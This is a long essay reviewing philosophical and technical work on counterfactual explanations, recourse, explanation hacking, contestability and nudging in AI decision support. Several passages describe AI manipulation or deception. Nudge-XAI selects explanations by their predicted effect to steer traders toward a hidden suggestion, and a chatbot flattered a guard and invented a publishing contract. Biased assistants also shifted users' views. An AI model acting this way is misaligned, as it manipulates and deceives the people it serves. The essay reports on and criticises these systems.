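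A lender that expects people to follow its advice has a reason to move the cut-off. Suppose everyone within five points of approval will make the necessary change. The lender can raise the cut-off from 30 to 35, and people who score between 30 and 35 will then raise their scores to reach it. The applicant with 25 points is now ten points short and gets no loan. Fokkema and colleagues show that a lender can use this method to approve exactly the people it would have approved without giving any advice. If the improvements are real, those people become safer borrowers and the lender's error rate can fall, but otherwise their effort achieves nothing.

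Advice can also fail when more people follow it than an institution can serve. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) models many applicants who receive recommendations from several institutions with limited resources. The best advice for each person may stop being valid once others act on theirs. If a lender can fund 100 more loans and 300 people reach the required score, 200 of them have done what the explanation described and still get no loan. The paper finds a gap in total welfare between letting each person pick the easiest route and having a central planner coordinate them.

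Lenders retrain their models, so the effects can also build up over time. Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, simulated this over 50 rounds. In each round, 5% of the people with unfavourable results received advice and followed it, and the model then learned from the changed data. The simulations covered three types of model and several search methods, including the one Wachter and colleagues proposed. On artificial data in which good and bad cases overlapped, the retrained models classified up to nearly 20% of people differently from the originals. The F-score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell by up to nearly 15 percentage points for the simplest model. On real data about credit card defaults, it fell by more than ten points on average.

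These shifts can change the result for people who never received any advice. In Altmeyer's illustration, the cut-off moves towards the people the model used to refuse. Later applicants then need smaller changes, and the bank lends to more people who are likely to default. A university in the same position might stop giving advice after noticing that more of its students fail, which would hurt future applicants. Altmeyer's bank behaves in the opposite way to the strategic lender because the two models make different assumptions. Fokkema and colleagues let the lender anticipate the effects of its advice, while Altmeyer's simulated lender treats everyone who follows the advice as a good borrower from then on, without checking whether they repay. The simulation also has no new applicants and assumes that everyone acts on the advice they get, so its figures show how such a process could develop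 and are not forecasts for a real bank.

As a remedy, Altmeyer proposes adding the burden on other people to the total that the search minimises, alongside the penalty for missing the required score and the burden on the applicant. One measure of the burden on others grows with the distance between the applicant's new record and the average record of people who already qualify. Another method aims the advice at a higher score, so that people end up safely past the cut-off. These methods reduced the shifts on artificial data, but the results on real data were weaker. They also make the advice more demanding on average. The applicant might read that she needs £14,000 more when £10,000 would have been enough. Altmeyer leaves open how much extra effort one person should make for the sake of others.

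## Arguments that explanations narrow the choices of affected people

When a lender refuses an applicant and sends her one of many true explanations, its choice of explanation influences which plan she considers first. A program may select the explanation, but people set the criteria, and they usually work for the lender. Critics argue that this gives the lender a kind of influence over her life that a refusal without an explanation would not.

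Most critics who argue that explanations narrow people's choices compare a short explanation with a better one rather than with no explanation. A refused loan applicant may be told that £10,000 more income would be enough, but not that she could ask for a smaller loan. A refusal without an explanation wouldn't have told her about the smaller loan either, and she now knows at least one way forward. Compared with no explanation, the short one narrows her choices only if it stops her from noticing an option she would otherwise have thought of, or leads her to choose a worse one than she would have found alone.

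### The autonomy paradox

A lender rarely knows enough about an applicant's life to tell which change would suit her. As Barocas and colleagues point out, whether she should look for a better-paid job may depend on whether she is ill, has a new baby, looks after an elderly parent or is saving to go back to college. If the lender guesses, it decides for her what is good for her. If it finds out about her circumstances, perhaps from social media, it intrudes on her privacy, which is itself part of autonomy. This is the autonomy paradox, in which the lender has to interfere with her autonomy to support it.

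The intrusion could also harm parts of borrowers' lives that have nothing to do with the loan. Barocas and colleagues draw on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it comes from. If lenders could see people's friendships, borrowers would have a reason to change or hide some friendships to get better credit.

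A good reply is that an applicant who finds the complete model overwhelming may be glad to tell the lender about her life in exchange for advice that fits it. People who hire a lawyer similarly hand over private information, leave some important decisions to someone else and often get answers they can't understand, yet hardly anyone would call this a loss of autonomy. Barocas and colleagues accept the comparison but point out that a lawyer has a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's best interests, while a lender has no such duty to someone it turns down. The client also chose her lawyer and can dismiss him.

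They suggest exploring a fiduciary duty for institutions that explain their decisions. The duty would be demanding, since a lender might have to tell an applicant that a competitor would give her a cheaper loan, or that she would be better off without a loan.

A simpler solution is to ask the applicant. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) propose in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* that people say which features they can change before the program searches for advice. People can also rank the features by difficulty or give each a score. The applicant can rule out a change of income without saying that she looks after her father, so the lender learns much less about her than it would from her social media.

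Limiting advice to the features a person can change leaves more people without realistic advice, as Budde and colleagues found on artificial loan data modelled on German credit records. People could change up to four features: income, savings, and the size and duration of the loan. One program used a complete description of how these features affect each other, and it could recommend a change only if the resulting record was at least as probable as the original. When everyone could change all four features, it found advice that would reverse the decision for 96% of people. The share fell to 80% with three features, 54% with two and 22% with one. A faster program still found advice that would work for 99% of people who could change only two features, but fewer than half of the resulting records were at least as probable as the originals.

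Budde and colleagues had no data on what real borrowers can change, so they chose the features at random. The percentages therefore show how quickly routes to approval run out in this model, and a real bank's figures could be quite different. Still, the result weakens the idea that better advice would solve the problem. Many people who can change only one or two features have no realistic route to approval, and they can't see this from an explanation based on changing all four.

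### The power of partial disclosure

Barocas and colleagues use the example of a lender to show that partial explanations give decision makers a new power. The explanation has to leave things out for the applicant's sake, and the lender decides what to leave out. Even a lender that knows the applicant well has to decide which interest rate its advice should help her get. It could ask her what rate she wants, choose the rate it thinks is right for her, or choose the one that makes it the most money. If it describes only how to get an expensive loan, she may assume that rate is the only one available.

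One remedy is to give people several explanations, or a tool that lets them try out changes. Some companies already offer such tools for credit scores. But someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model, and lenders that want to protect trade secrets or prevent gaming are unlikely to permit much exploration. At a minimum, Barocas and colleagues want the law to require decision makers to disclose how they generate their explanations. Few applicants could do much with a description of a distance measure, but a regulator or consumer group could use it to check whether a lender's advice tends to favour expensive loans.

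### Whose problem is it?

In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) object to actionable advice even when the lender means well. They reject what they call the recourse-first view, that feasible and actionable explanations are ethically better than other kinds.

In one example, a fire spreads quickly through an apartment building because the developer broke safety regulations by using flammable materials. When the tenants ask why the fire spread, the landlord could truthfully tell them that it would not have done so if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountain walls instead. The tenants could do this in their next apartment. But the explanation also shifts responsibility from the landlord to them, and they might never find out that they have a claim for damages.

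The same thing can happen with a loan. A bank refuses a 65-year-old, and two counterfactual explanations are true:

- Retirement: the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had been five to ten years younger.
- Debt: the bank would have approved it if the applicant had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year.

In this example, age weighed most heavily in the decision, and the explanation about retirement describes the smallest change. A program that selects actionable explanations will discard that one, since nobody can become younger, and will send the explanation about debt. The applicant then sees the refusal as a problem with their finances, and the bank does not have to defend its use of age.

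The fire example makes the argument look stronger than it is. The landlord broke the law, whereas a lender that refuses someone with a low income may have done nothing wrong, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh agree that responsibility sometimes belongs with the applicant. A counterfactual explanation also doesn't assign blame by itself. A reader who learns that she needed £45,000 could conclude that she should earn more or that the bank requires too much. Thought experiments like these can't show which conclusion people actually draw. But the case of the 65-year-old doesn't depend on how anyone reads the notice, because the notice leaves out the fact they would need in order to object.

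Sullivan and Kasirzadeh add that advice can imply norms about how to live. Advice to reduce debt by cutting non-essential spending assumes a view of what is essential, and a borrower who spends the money on her church or family gatherings may disagree. Advice to save more for retirement puts the future ahead of relatives who need support now. Telling a teacher that an engineer would have got the loan ignores the obstacles to changing careers. Any practical advice implies such norms, including advice from friends, but it is more worrying from a lender because the applicant needs something from the lender and thousands of people may get the same advice.

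### Explanation hacking

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh warn that one decision may have thousands of counterfactual explanations, and a company can search through them until it finds one that suits its purposes. They call this explanation hacking and compare it to p-hacking, in which scientists add data or switch comparisons until a result becomes statistically significant. Explanation hacking doesn't require bad intentions. A company that tailors explanations to what each group wants to hear could end up giving different groups incompatible explanations, and people would learn little about the decision from any of them.

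*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob's model refuses Alice a loan. He tells her that she would have got it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. Bob also knew that she would have got the loan if she had been a man. He had said that he prefers explanations that change as few features as possible, and by that standard he should have given her the one about gender.

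Alice followed good advice and got her loan, but it took two years, and she might have got it sooner by challenging the decision. An experiment that measured only whether she understood the explanation, acted on it and got the loan would count the explanation as a success.

Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as reporting any explanation other than the one that ranks highest under the provider's own procedure and criterion, and they ask whether an auditor could detect it. In their test on the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records, the provider secretly avoids any explanation that mentions sex, relationship or marital status. If the provider claims to pick the explanation with the smallest overall change, an auditor with the provider's full code can see within ten cases that some explanations are not the best available. If the provider claims to pick the explanation that changes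 the fewest features, the auditor can detect cherry-picking in none of the first ten cases and only eight of the first 100.

Averages are no more reliable, because many search programs use random numbers and their results vary from run to run. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, one with all features allowed and one with the sensitive features excluded. In 25 pairs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one, so by that measure the manipulated explanations looked better than the unmanipulated ones.

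Borrowing a remedy from the sciences, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose that companies register their methods and assumptions in advance and keep to them, even when the resulting explanation is not what the recipient hoped for. This would prevent Bob from choosing his criterion after seeing Alice's case, but he could still try several methods in private and register the one that mentions gender least. An auditor can check that an explanation follows from the method Bob disclosed but cannot know what else he tried, which is why Hinns and colleagues have more confidence in standard procedures than in catching offenders afterwards.

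### Explanations that aim at understanding

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would prioritize understanding over recourse. An explanation should identify the core factors behind a decision and leave out the peripheral ones. For example, the moon's gravity has some effect on when an apple falls, but an explanation of why apples fall should cover ripening and the earth's gravity. By this standard, the bank should give the 65-year-old the explanation about retirement. It can add the explanation about debt, but only as a recommendation, not as the reason for the refusal.

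Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think the applicant is freer for knowing a reason they can't act on, because people plan better when they know which possibilities are closed. The example also supports this view in a way they don't mention. The applicant gets older while paying off the $50,000, and age counts heavily against them, so by the time they reach the debt and income in the explanation, these may no longer be enough. The applicant can foresee this only if they know about the age factor. They can then look for a lender that gives it less weight, object to its use or give up the plan before spending years on it.

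All of these options lie outside the bank's model. If there is no other lender and the law allows the bank to use age, learning the true reason gives the applicant no new option, though it may still save wasted effort. Rubel and colleagues argue that Carmen Arroyo had an interest in understanding what happened to her son's application whether or not she could change it, and the true reason may also satisfy an interest of this kind. But an applicant who hears only about retirement may wrongly conclude that nothing can be done. The 65-year-old therefore has the most options when given both explanations, and on this point Sullivan and Kasirzadeh are less opposed to recourse than their argument first suggests.

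The proposal's weakness is that nobody can yet say in general which factors are the core ones. The applicant who scored 25 when she needed 30 got most of her points from her income, would have closed the gap with more time in her job, and lost four points because of her debt. Any of these could pass for the main reason. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh mention some possible tests, such as whether a factor matters across many applicants or how close a counterfactual is to the model's cut-off, but closeness depends on the same arbitrary distance measures as before. They acknowledge that they offer no method and that someone could still search for a "core" reason that suits them. They also accept that counterfactual explanations may be the wrong tool for understanding a decision.

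### Steering and contesting

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that institutions can also use recourse advice to steer people's financial or educational choices, which may be paternalistic even when the choices are good. Computer scientists have for some time treated explanations as a way to influence behavior. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, look for the decision policy and set of explanations that together produce the highest utility when people respond strategically. Even with a fixed policy, finding the best set of explanations is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. They also show that requiring more diverse explanations can give people across the whole population a reason to improve.

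This kind of steering does not necessarily harm people. A borrower, for example, may welcome an explanation that makes them more likely to repay. But the calculation selects explanations for their effect on behaviour, and it gives no obvious reason to choose one that leads someone to file a complaint.

Huang and Grote think that complaints need separate treatment. Beretta illustrates part of the difference with Mario, a homeowner who has been refused a loan for a renovation. Mario can ask what led to the refusal and how to improve his chances next time. Huang and Grote add the question of whether he has grounds to get the refusal withdrawn. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, so that someone has to review the case.

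Recourse is about getting a better result from the next decision, whereas contestability is about challenging the last one. Recourse also assumes that the applicant and the institution cooperate, and that the applicant accepts the decision as sound and trusts the advice. Someone who contests a decision suspects it was wrong, and the institution may have an interest in hiding any mistake.

Advising people how to get a better decision and helping them challenge an unfair one usually require different facts. Useful advice concerns things people can change, but people can't change most of the features that institutions are not allowed to use, such as race, gender or age. Huang and Grote describe a job applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience, the smallest change that would have been enough. He would also have got it if he had been white. If he hears only about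 the experience, he may spend a year qualifying for a job the employer should already have given him.

This example also counts against putting understanding first. The model could give far more weight overall to experience than to race, so an accurate account of the core factors in Kenji's rejection might leave race out. Yet if changing only his race would have reversed the decision, he has grounds to object. The example supports Huang and Grote's conclusion that someone who wants to contest a decision needs more than the main reason for it.

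Giving people every relevant fact is hard. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires checking combinations of features as well as single features. If each feature has one alternative value, two features give three cases to check, five give 31, and each further feature roughly doubles the number.

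Counterfactual explanations are poorly suited to revealing some errors. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. She would discover the mistake only if the explanation happened to mention that ratio and a required figure that she already meets. The bank could much more easily show her the data it holds and ask whether they are correct.

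For the other cases, they propose letting people ask the model a limited number of questions. Kenji could ask what would have happened if he had been white, and the employer could not hide the answer by choosing a different explanation. Because Kenji knows his own circumstances, the employer would not have to collect information about them. This would partly resolve the autonomy paradox and help limit explanation hacking.

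Sullivan and Kasirzadeh are wary of tools that let people browse counterfactuals, because these tools encourage people to search for the answer they want. Their worry makes sense if the aim is to find the main reason for a decision. It has less force when someone contests a decision, since one true counterfactual about a forbidden feature can be enough to justify a review, however many questions it took to find.

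In practice, the number of questions has to stay small because the answers could expose the model or other people's data. Many people also won't know what to ask. Kyle Behm, for example, knew that he had bipolar disorder but may not have realised that it was relevant to a personality test. Huang and Grote, like Vredenburgh, would therefore provide case workers to help, and they admit that counterfactual explanations are then not as cheap as they first seemed.

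### More than one way forward

Other philosophers have tried to improve recourse instead of demoting it. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, agree that recourse advice is not really an explanation and may hide the main reason for a decision. They think it should be judged as a recommendation, using a standard from the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach.

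The capability approach distinguishes what people actually do or are, called functionings, from what they have a real opportunity to do or be, called capabilities. Someone who could cycle to work but takes the bus has the capability without the functioning. A formal possibility is not enough for a capability, because illness, discrimination, climate and other factors can affect how well people turn the same resources into results. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien count recourse as a capability. An applicant has it only if she has a real opportunity to follow the advice, and she has more freedom if she can choose among several good options.

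On the capability approach, a program should widen the range of things the applicant could really do, rather than try to predict which option she will like and show her that one, as a program that aims to satisfy preferences would. It should leave the choice to her, even if she then decides that the loan is not worth the trouble. The options should differ in how long they take and what resources they need, because a second explanation that also requires more income adds little to the first. Only 16 of the 60 methods in one cited survey required the options to be diverse, and these mostly measured diversity as distance between records.

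People given too many options may find it harder to act on any of them, and Sullivan and Verreault-Julien leave it to user studies to determine the right number. They also warn against withholding difficult recommendations. A lender that doesn't recommend evening classes to a loan applicant because they seem too hard for her may lead her to believe that they are.

The same concern applies to the method of asking people what they can change. Budde and colleagues assume that people will answer truthfully, since a false answer would only get them worse advice. But a truthful answer can be mistaken. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien describe a woman who doesn't regard more education as an option because her community would disapprove. If she marks education as something she can't change, the program will never suggest it, and her options will stay as narrow as her community made them. If the program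 suggests it anyway, it overrides her judgment. It seems better to mention the option once and let her reject it, but this brings back some of the guesswork that the questions were meant to remove.

The capability approach is a convincing reply to the complaint that an explanation names one path and ignores the rest. It helps the 65-year-old and Kenji less, because a varied list of recommendations can still leave out age and race. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien say that recourse can mask bias. They assume that recourse is desirable and ask how to provide it well, and they add that a system with good recommendations must still meet other ethical standards.

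### Options without a say in the goal

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that recourse begins after someone has already fixed the target, such as credit, admission or a job. Recourse helps people reach that target but does not address how they came to want it. On this view, a person could have many good routes to a loan and still have had little say in whether a loan was the right thing to want.

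The argument uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting and drifting. People opt when they face a life-changing and often irreversible choice as their own, aware of the life they are giving up. They drift when they commit themselves to a future through a series of small steps without noticing. Ji's illusion of opting occurs when an AI system appears to offer people a meaningful choice while weakening their ability to form and question their own goals. This can happen even when people have plenty of options, so a longer list of recommendations would not fix it.

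Ji's main examples concern AI's influence on what people hope for and have little to do with explanations of decisions. In one, a chatbot praised the poems of a security guard in Guangdong over several months and promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It had made up the contract and the meeting where he was to sign it. In the other, a student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, but AI is also changing the entry-level jobs that the degree leads to. Nobody had refused the guard or the student anything, and neither was reading an explanation of a decision.

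The loan applicant, by contrast, wanted a car to reach a better job before the lender's system dealt with her, so the explanation did not give her that goal. Ji's objection applies to her only if the advice gradually changes her goals, for example if she turns down a course she would have liked because it would interrupt her employment record. The objection applies more directly to decisions about education and careers. A university that rejects someone and tells him which subjects to take may shape several years of his life, and he may drift into a profession by following one reasonable piece of advice after another. Ji offers no evidence of how often this happens.

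Even where the objection holds, a better explanation could answer only part of it. The applicant has no influence over what the lender's score measures. To gain any, she would need a say in the rules, which Vredenburgh includes in self-advocacy. Ji asks institutions to state the limits of what their systems can determine and the values they assume, to keep records of the assumptions behind their recommendations, and to give people a second chance when a recommended path fails. The lender could make a small start by stating in the refusal notice that the score predicts whether she will repay the loan, not whether the loan would be good for her.

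## Arguments that explanations steer people who decide with AI advice

A manager choosing between two job candidates has more power over the result than an applicant refused a loan, because he can interview either candidate whatever the system recommends. An explanation may still affect which one he picks. Over the years, explanations may also affect how well he judges candidates and what he looks for in them.

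### Nudges and boosts

An explanation could steer the manager towards one candidate, or it could make him a better judge of candidates. In Franklin's terms, the first would be a nudge and the second a boost. Unlike a nudge, a boost works only if people are aware of it and want to learn.

Franklin puts both feature attributions for a single case and concept-based explanations, which describe a result with familiar ideas such as "leadership", closer to nudges. Both give the manager a little information, and make it stand out, just when he has to decide whether to accept a recommendation. Franklin puts attributions that cover a model's decisions in general closer to boosts because they could teach the manager which factors matter in hiring. Counterfactual explanations are also closer to boosts because they could teach him when the system is likely to be wrong.

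To tell nudges and boosts apart, Franklin proposes testing people with the AI and then without it. Four groups of doctors look for pneumonia in X-rays: one without AI, one with AI, one with AI and explanations of single cases, and one with AI and general explanations. Two weeks later, all four groups repeat the task without AI. Suppose doctors find 70% of cases unaided and 85% with the AI and an explanation. If they still find 84% two weeks later, they have learned something, but if they find 71%, the explanation helped only while it was on the screen. The group without AI is essential because doctors the AI never helped would also do equally well in both sessions.

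This test measures learning, but an explanation can both teach and steer people. When the manager reads "With two more years in sales, this candidate would have made the shortlist," he learns that the system counts sales experience. But many other sentences about the candidate would also have been true, and if the manager mostly reads about sales, he may come to think that little else matters. How someone selected an explanation therefore matters at least as much as what kind it is.

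People can still think while being nudged. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that nudges work through heuristics, simple rules for deciding on the basis of a few considerations. One such rule is to count the points for and against each option and pick the option with the best total. A busy manager can sensibly use this rule and drop it when he sees a better way to decide. But anyone who knows he uses it can influence the total by choosing which points to show him. Parmer mainly worries that designers can use people's own good reasoning to get them to make the choices the designers want.

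### Selecting explanations by their effect

In *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, Yosuke Fukuchi and Seiji Yamada describe their method, Nudge-XAI, as deliberately guiding users to a particular decision by biasing the explanations they get, without forcing them. The method is inspired by libertarian paternalism, the idea of leading people to better choices while respecting their freedom to choose otherwise.

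Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, tested a first version on people trading one company's shares in a simulation. Participants started with three million virtual yen and traded for 60 days. Each day had six steps:

1. The participant looks at a price chart and enters a first order.
2. A prediction model estimates the chances that the price will rise, stay roughly level or fall. Nine explanations are available: three heat maps of the chart and six sentences, with one map and two sentences for each outcome.
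3. A separate trading program calculates what the participant should order. The participant never sees this suggestion.
4. A user model, trained on the behaviour of earlier participants, predicts the final order for each combination of explanations. The system can show or hide each of the nine, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations.
5. The system picks the combination that makes this difference smallest: |predicted order − suggested order|.
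6. The participant sees the price prediction and the selected explanations, then enters a final order.

For example, suppose the trading program suggests buying 300 shares. If the user model predicts that the participant will buy 100 after one set of explanations, 280 after another and 450 after a third, the system shows the second set.

This formula does not measure whether an explanation is accurate or important. To produce the sentences, the researchers asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, to justify each of the three outcomes from the chart. The sentences are therefore arguments for possible outcomes and do not describe how the prediction model reached its result. When the price fell steeply around day 16, the system showed explanations for a level price as well as for a fall, and Fukuchi and Yamada think this may have led people to sell more. To get people to buy a moderate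 amount, the system sometimes showed the heat map for a rise without the sentences.

### What happened in the trials

In a 60-day period when the prediction model was right 75% of the time, 39 people traded with selected explanations. They followed the hidden suggestions more closely than earlier groups who saw all nine explanations or only those for the most likely outcome, and they generally made more money. Another 35 people traded in a period when the model was right only a third of the time, no better than chance. Selecting explanations did not bring their orders closer to the suggestions, and they did worse than people who saw all nine. One-sided explanations seem to help when the AI is right, but a real trader can't know in advance how accurate it will be in a given period.

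Fukuchi and Yamada's *Dynamic Explanation Emphasis in Human-XAI Interaction with Communication Robot* (2024) describes a second trial, in which participants had one million yen and 45 days. A robot in a video read the explanations aloud and emphasised some of them by raising its voice, swinging its left arm and lighting up the rims of its eyes. The table shows participants' average gains under different rules for what to emphasise.

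| What the robot emphasised | Participants | Average gain (yen) | Standard deviation (yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 7,900 | 39,200 |
| Explanations for the most likely outcome | 38 | 8,700 | 32,300 |
| Random explanations, weighted by the predicted chances | 88 | 15,200 | 28,200 |
| Explanations expected to lead people to the trading program's suggestion | 51 | 11,400 | 34,500 |
| Explanations expected to lead people to a suggestion that was always right | 53 | 26,300 | 43,400 |

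The second row's average and standard deviation leave out one participant with an extremely high result. The always-right version used the next day's price, so nobody could build it for real trading. The practical version did worse than random emphasis, although its trading program would have earned 90,000 yen on its own. The differences between the groups are small compared with the spread within them, and the researchers recruited the last two groups separately, so the ranking is uncertain.

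Fukuchi and Yamada suggest that some participants lost trust in the robot after its guidance failed, and then resisted it. They also found that, in the first three groups, people who heard some emphasis had more similar results than people who heard none, with fewer poor performers but also fewer excellent ones.

### Does Nudge-XAI protect autonomy?

In *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, Fukuchi and Yamada argue that their method respected people's freedom of choice and enhanced their autonomy, because people responded to it in different ways. Trading records show that of the 51 people who used the practical version of the robot, 16 followed its hidden suggestions closely, 14 followed them late, 10 traded little, and 11 often did the opposite.

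This conclusion is too strong. Fukuchi and Yamada's sorting method always produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, and they asked for four. The variety shows that people could resist the influence, but not that those who followed it did so for their own reasons. Fukuchi and Yamada also propose strengthening the nudge for people who react late and weakening it for people who do the opposite of what it suggests, so that fewer go against the suggestion. If this worked, responses would vary less, and by their own argument there would be less evidence of autonomy.

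A more basic objection is that the system chooses for the user. It selects a decision first and then the reasons most likely to lead the user to it. Fukuchi and Yamada hid the system's suggestion so that people would have more autonomy, but a visible suggestion is easier to dispute. A manager who reads "interview the first candidate" can refuse, ask for the case against that candidate, and notice over time if such advice turns out badly. A trader who sees only selected reasons can't do this, because she doesn't know which decision they were chosen to produce.

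In the method's defence, any short explanation leaves things out, and the system was designed to make money, which the traders also wanted. Someone might reasonably sign up for such help. Hiring is different because people disagree about what makes a good candidate, so the system may not be designed to find the candidates the manager wants. A developer can also select explanations without aiming at a particular decision. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) choose them according to what decision-makers consider relevant to the task.

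### When giving reasons becomes manipulation

The sentences in Nudge-XAI need not be false, and the aim is to benefit the user. On one account of manipulation, this is not enough to clear it. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, defends the indifference view, which defines manipulation by two conditions:

- The influence aims at some effect on a person.
- The influencer did not choose the method in order to reveal reasons to that person.

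Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) gives the example of a politician who offers voters rational arguments only because she expects arguments to win the election. She manipulates the voters even if her arguments are good, because she is indifferent to whether her method shows them what reasons they have. Nudge-XAI closely fits this account of manipulation, since its formula selects explanations only by their predicted effect.

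A rival view defines manipulation as exploiting people's weaknesses. The philosopher Hao Wang uses this definition to criticise openness about the FICO score, which most US lenders use. People who learn that the score rewards paying on time may come to see paying on time as a natural norm and stop asking whether the system is fair, which benefits lenders. Klenk replies that following norms is a normal human trait, not a weakness, and that if the system is unfair, the fault lies with the system, not with openness about it. He agrees that openness can manipulate, but only when whoever provides it doesn't care whether it reveals reasons.

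On the indifference view, whether an explanation is manipulative depends on why someone chose it, so one explanation can be manipulative while an identical one is not. In Klenk's *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency* (2024), an organisation explains its credit-rating system to satisfy the law and win users' trust. The explanation is manipulative if the organisation did not design it to show why the system deserves trust, even if it informs people well. A manager can't tell from the text why the explanation was chosen, but an auditor could ask the developers or look for the selection rule in the code.

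Critics have raised two objections. First, in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) argues that standard accounts of manipulation require an intention or attitude that is often missing when algorithms select content, and would focus on the risk to autonomy instead. Klenk answers that a function is enough for manipulation. A video site's recommendations can have the function of keeping people watching, whatever any individual designer intended. Second, in *Algorithmic Transparency, Manipulation, and Two Concepts of Liberty*, Franke (2024) connects the indifference view with positive liberty, the freedom to live by one's "higher self", and warns that authorities may claim to know what people's higher selves want. Klenk replies that the view only requires influencers to reveal reasons, not people to reach a particular conclusion.

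Klenk also accepts that manipulation can be permissible and that the account may apply too widely to generative AI. So calling an explanation manipulative identifies a fault in how someone chose it, but doesn't settle whether to forbid it. The harm depends on what the explanation leads people to do.

### Isn't giving reasons a form of respect?

People often give each other reasons, and doing so usually respects the other person's freedom. A colleague who recommends a candidate and says why treats the manager as someone who can weigh her reasons and disagree. She would respect him less if she gave him an order or kept her reasons to herself. On the indifference view, too, showing people their reasons is the ideal that manipulation falls short of. The philosopher Neil Levy, whose view Parmer discusses, extends the point to nudges, which he thinks can draw people's attention to a consideration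 and lead them to give it due weight. Klenk adds that people depend on each other to learn which options are open to them.

This is a good reply to anyone who distrusts every persuasive explanation. It defends explanations that give the manager the considerations behind a recommendation, but not a system that would give him different reasons if they persuaded him more effectively. His colleague also chooses her words for their effect, but she can't test 512 versions on a model of him first, and he can ask her what she left out. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards on manipulation than people ordinarily do. The reply also assumes that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the recommendation, but Karvonen and Marks's experiment with CVs showed that they may not be.

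### Labelling the influence

One proposal based on the indifference view is to label AI outputs with an account of the influence they exert. Petrocchi, Tiribelli and colleagues, in *Beyond Technical Transparency*, suggest four kinds of label for language models:

- Informative labels show how the model interpreted the request, for example which points in a question shaped the answer.
- Justificatory labels give the rationale for a response. A homework assistant could explain that it won't give the solution because it wants the student to work it out.
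- Causal labels trace what produced the output.
- Precautionary labels warn about uncertainty, for example by giving a confidence level.

Petrocchi and colleagues plan to compare the decisions of people who see these labels with those of people who don't, and to ask users how much they trust the explanations. They acknowledge that having the same system influence the user and write the labels is a serious problem. A label may then be one more persuasive text that doesn't reflect how the model works. Measuring trust is also risky, because developers who adjust the labels to get higher ratings would be designing them to win trust, which Klenk objects to in the credit-rating example.

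Labels would be more reliable if they came from the rule that selects the explanations. For Nudge-XAI, an honest label might read: "We chose these two explanations out of nine because we expect them to lead you to buy about 300 shares." The trader would then know what the system was suggesting and could ask for the other seven explanations. The nudge might stop working, but if it works only while people don't know about it, that is a reason to doubt that it respects their autonomy.

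### Losing skills and changing values

Even if no single explanation manipulates the manager, he may become less autonomous after relying on the system for hundreds of decisions. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) examine this kind of loss in people who use AI to make skilled decisions. They focus on a person's autonomy within a particular field of work. This autonomy requires skilled competence and values that are the person's own.

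Using a tool competently includes knowing when to rely on it and when to question it. Radiologists can see when a patient isn't holding their breath during an MRI scan and pause the scan, but AI systems rarely show such signs of failure and can be wrong with high confidence. Without these signs, the manager can't easily tell which recommendations to check.

Skills can also fade, or never develop. Buijsman and colleagues cite financial professionals who reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to work without it. In another study, students gave good feedback on each other's work with AI prompts, but wrote shorter and more generic comments once the prompts were gone. Some lost skills matter little. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, which rarely causes problems. But calculators are far more reliable than AI systems, and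 their serious failures are easier to spot.

The argument about values is more speculative. Buijsman and colleagues argue that people can judge whether a change in their values fits who they are only if they can notice it. They cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with an AI assistant that was biased for or against it. The participants' posts and later opinions tended towards the assistant's side. Only 10% detected the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it didn't. In another experiment, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making more errors when they no longer had its help.

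Neither experiment tested explanations of recommendations, and making mistakes about images is different from changing one's values. Buijsman and colleagues hypothesize that such shifts build up over time. This is plausible for rationales, since a manager who reads hundreds of them praising people who "should settle in quickly" could come to prefer candidates who fit in, without deciding to. Buijsman and colleagues consider this an especially worrying kind of manipulation. People may regain a lost skill once the AI is taken away, but someone whose values have changed may not know which of them were originally their own.

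### Design patterns for keeping autonomy

Buijsman and colleagues don't expect current explanation methods to solve these problems, because in the studies they cite, explanations did not help people tell correct outputs from wrong ones. They propose changing how people and AI systems work together.

They would first add warnings for cases where the system is likely to fail, such as a candidate whose career is unlike any in the training data. A warning can also point to facts the system doesn't take into account. NarxCare, which predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted, can count painkillers the patient bought for a pet. A check for prescriptions from vets would give the doctor a reason to doubt the result.

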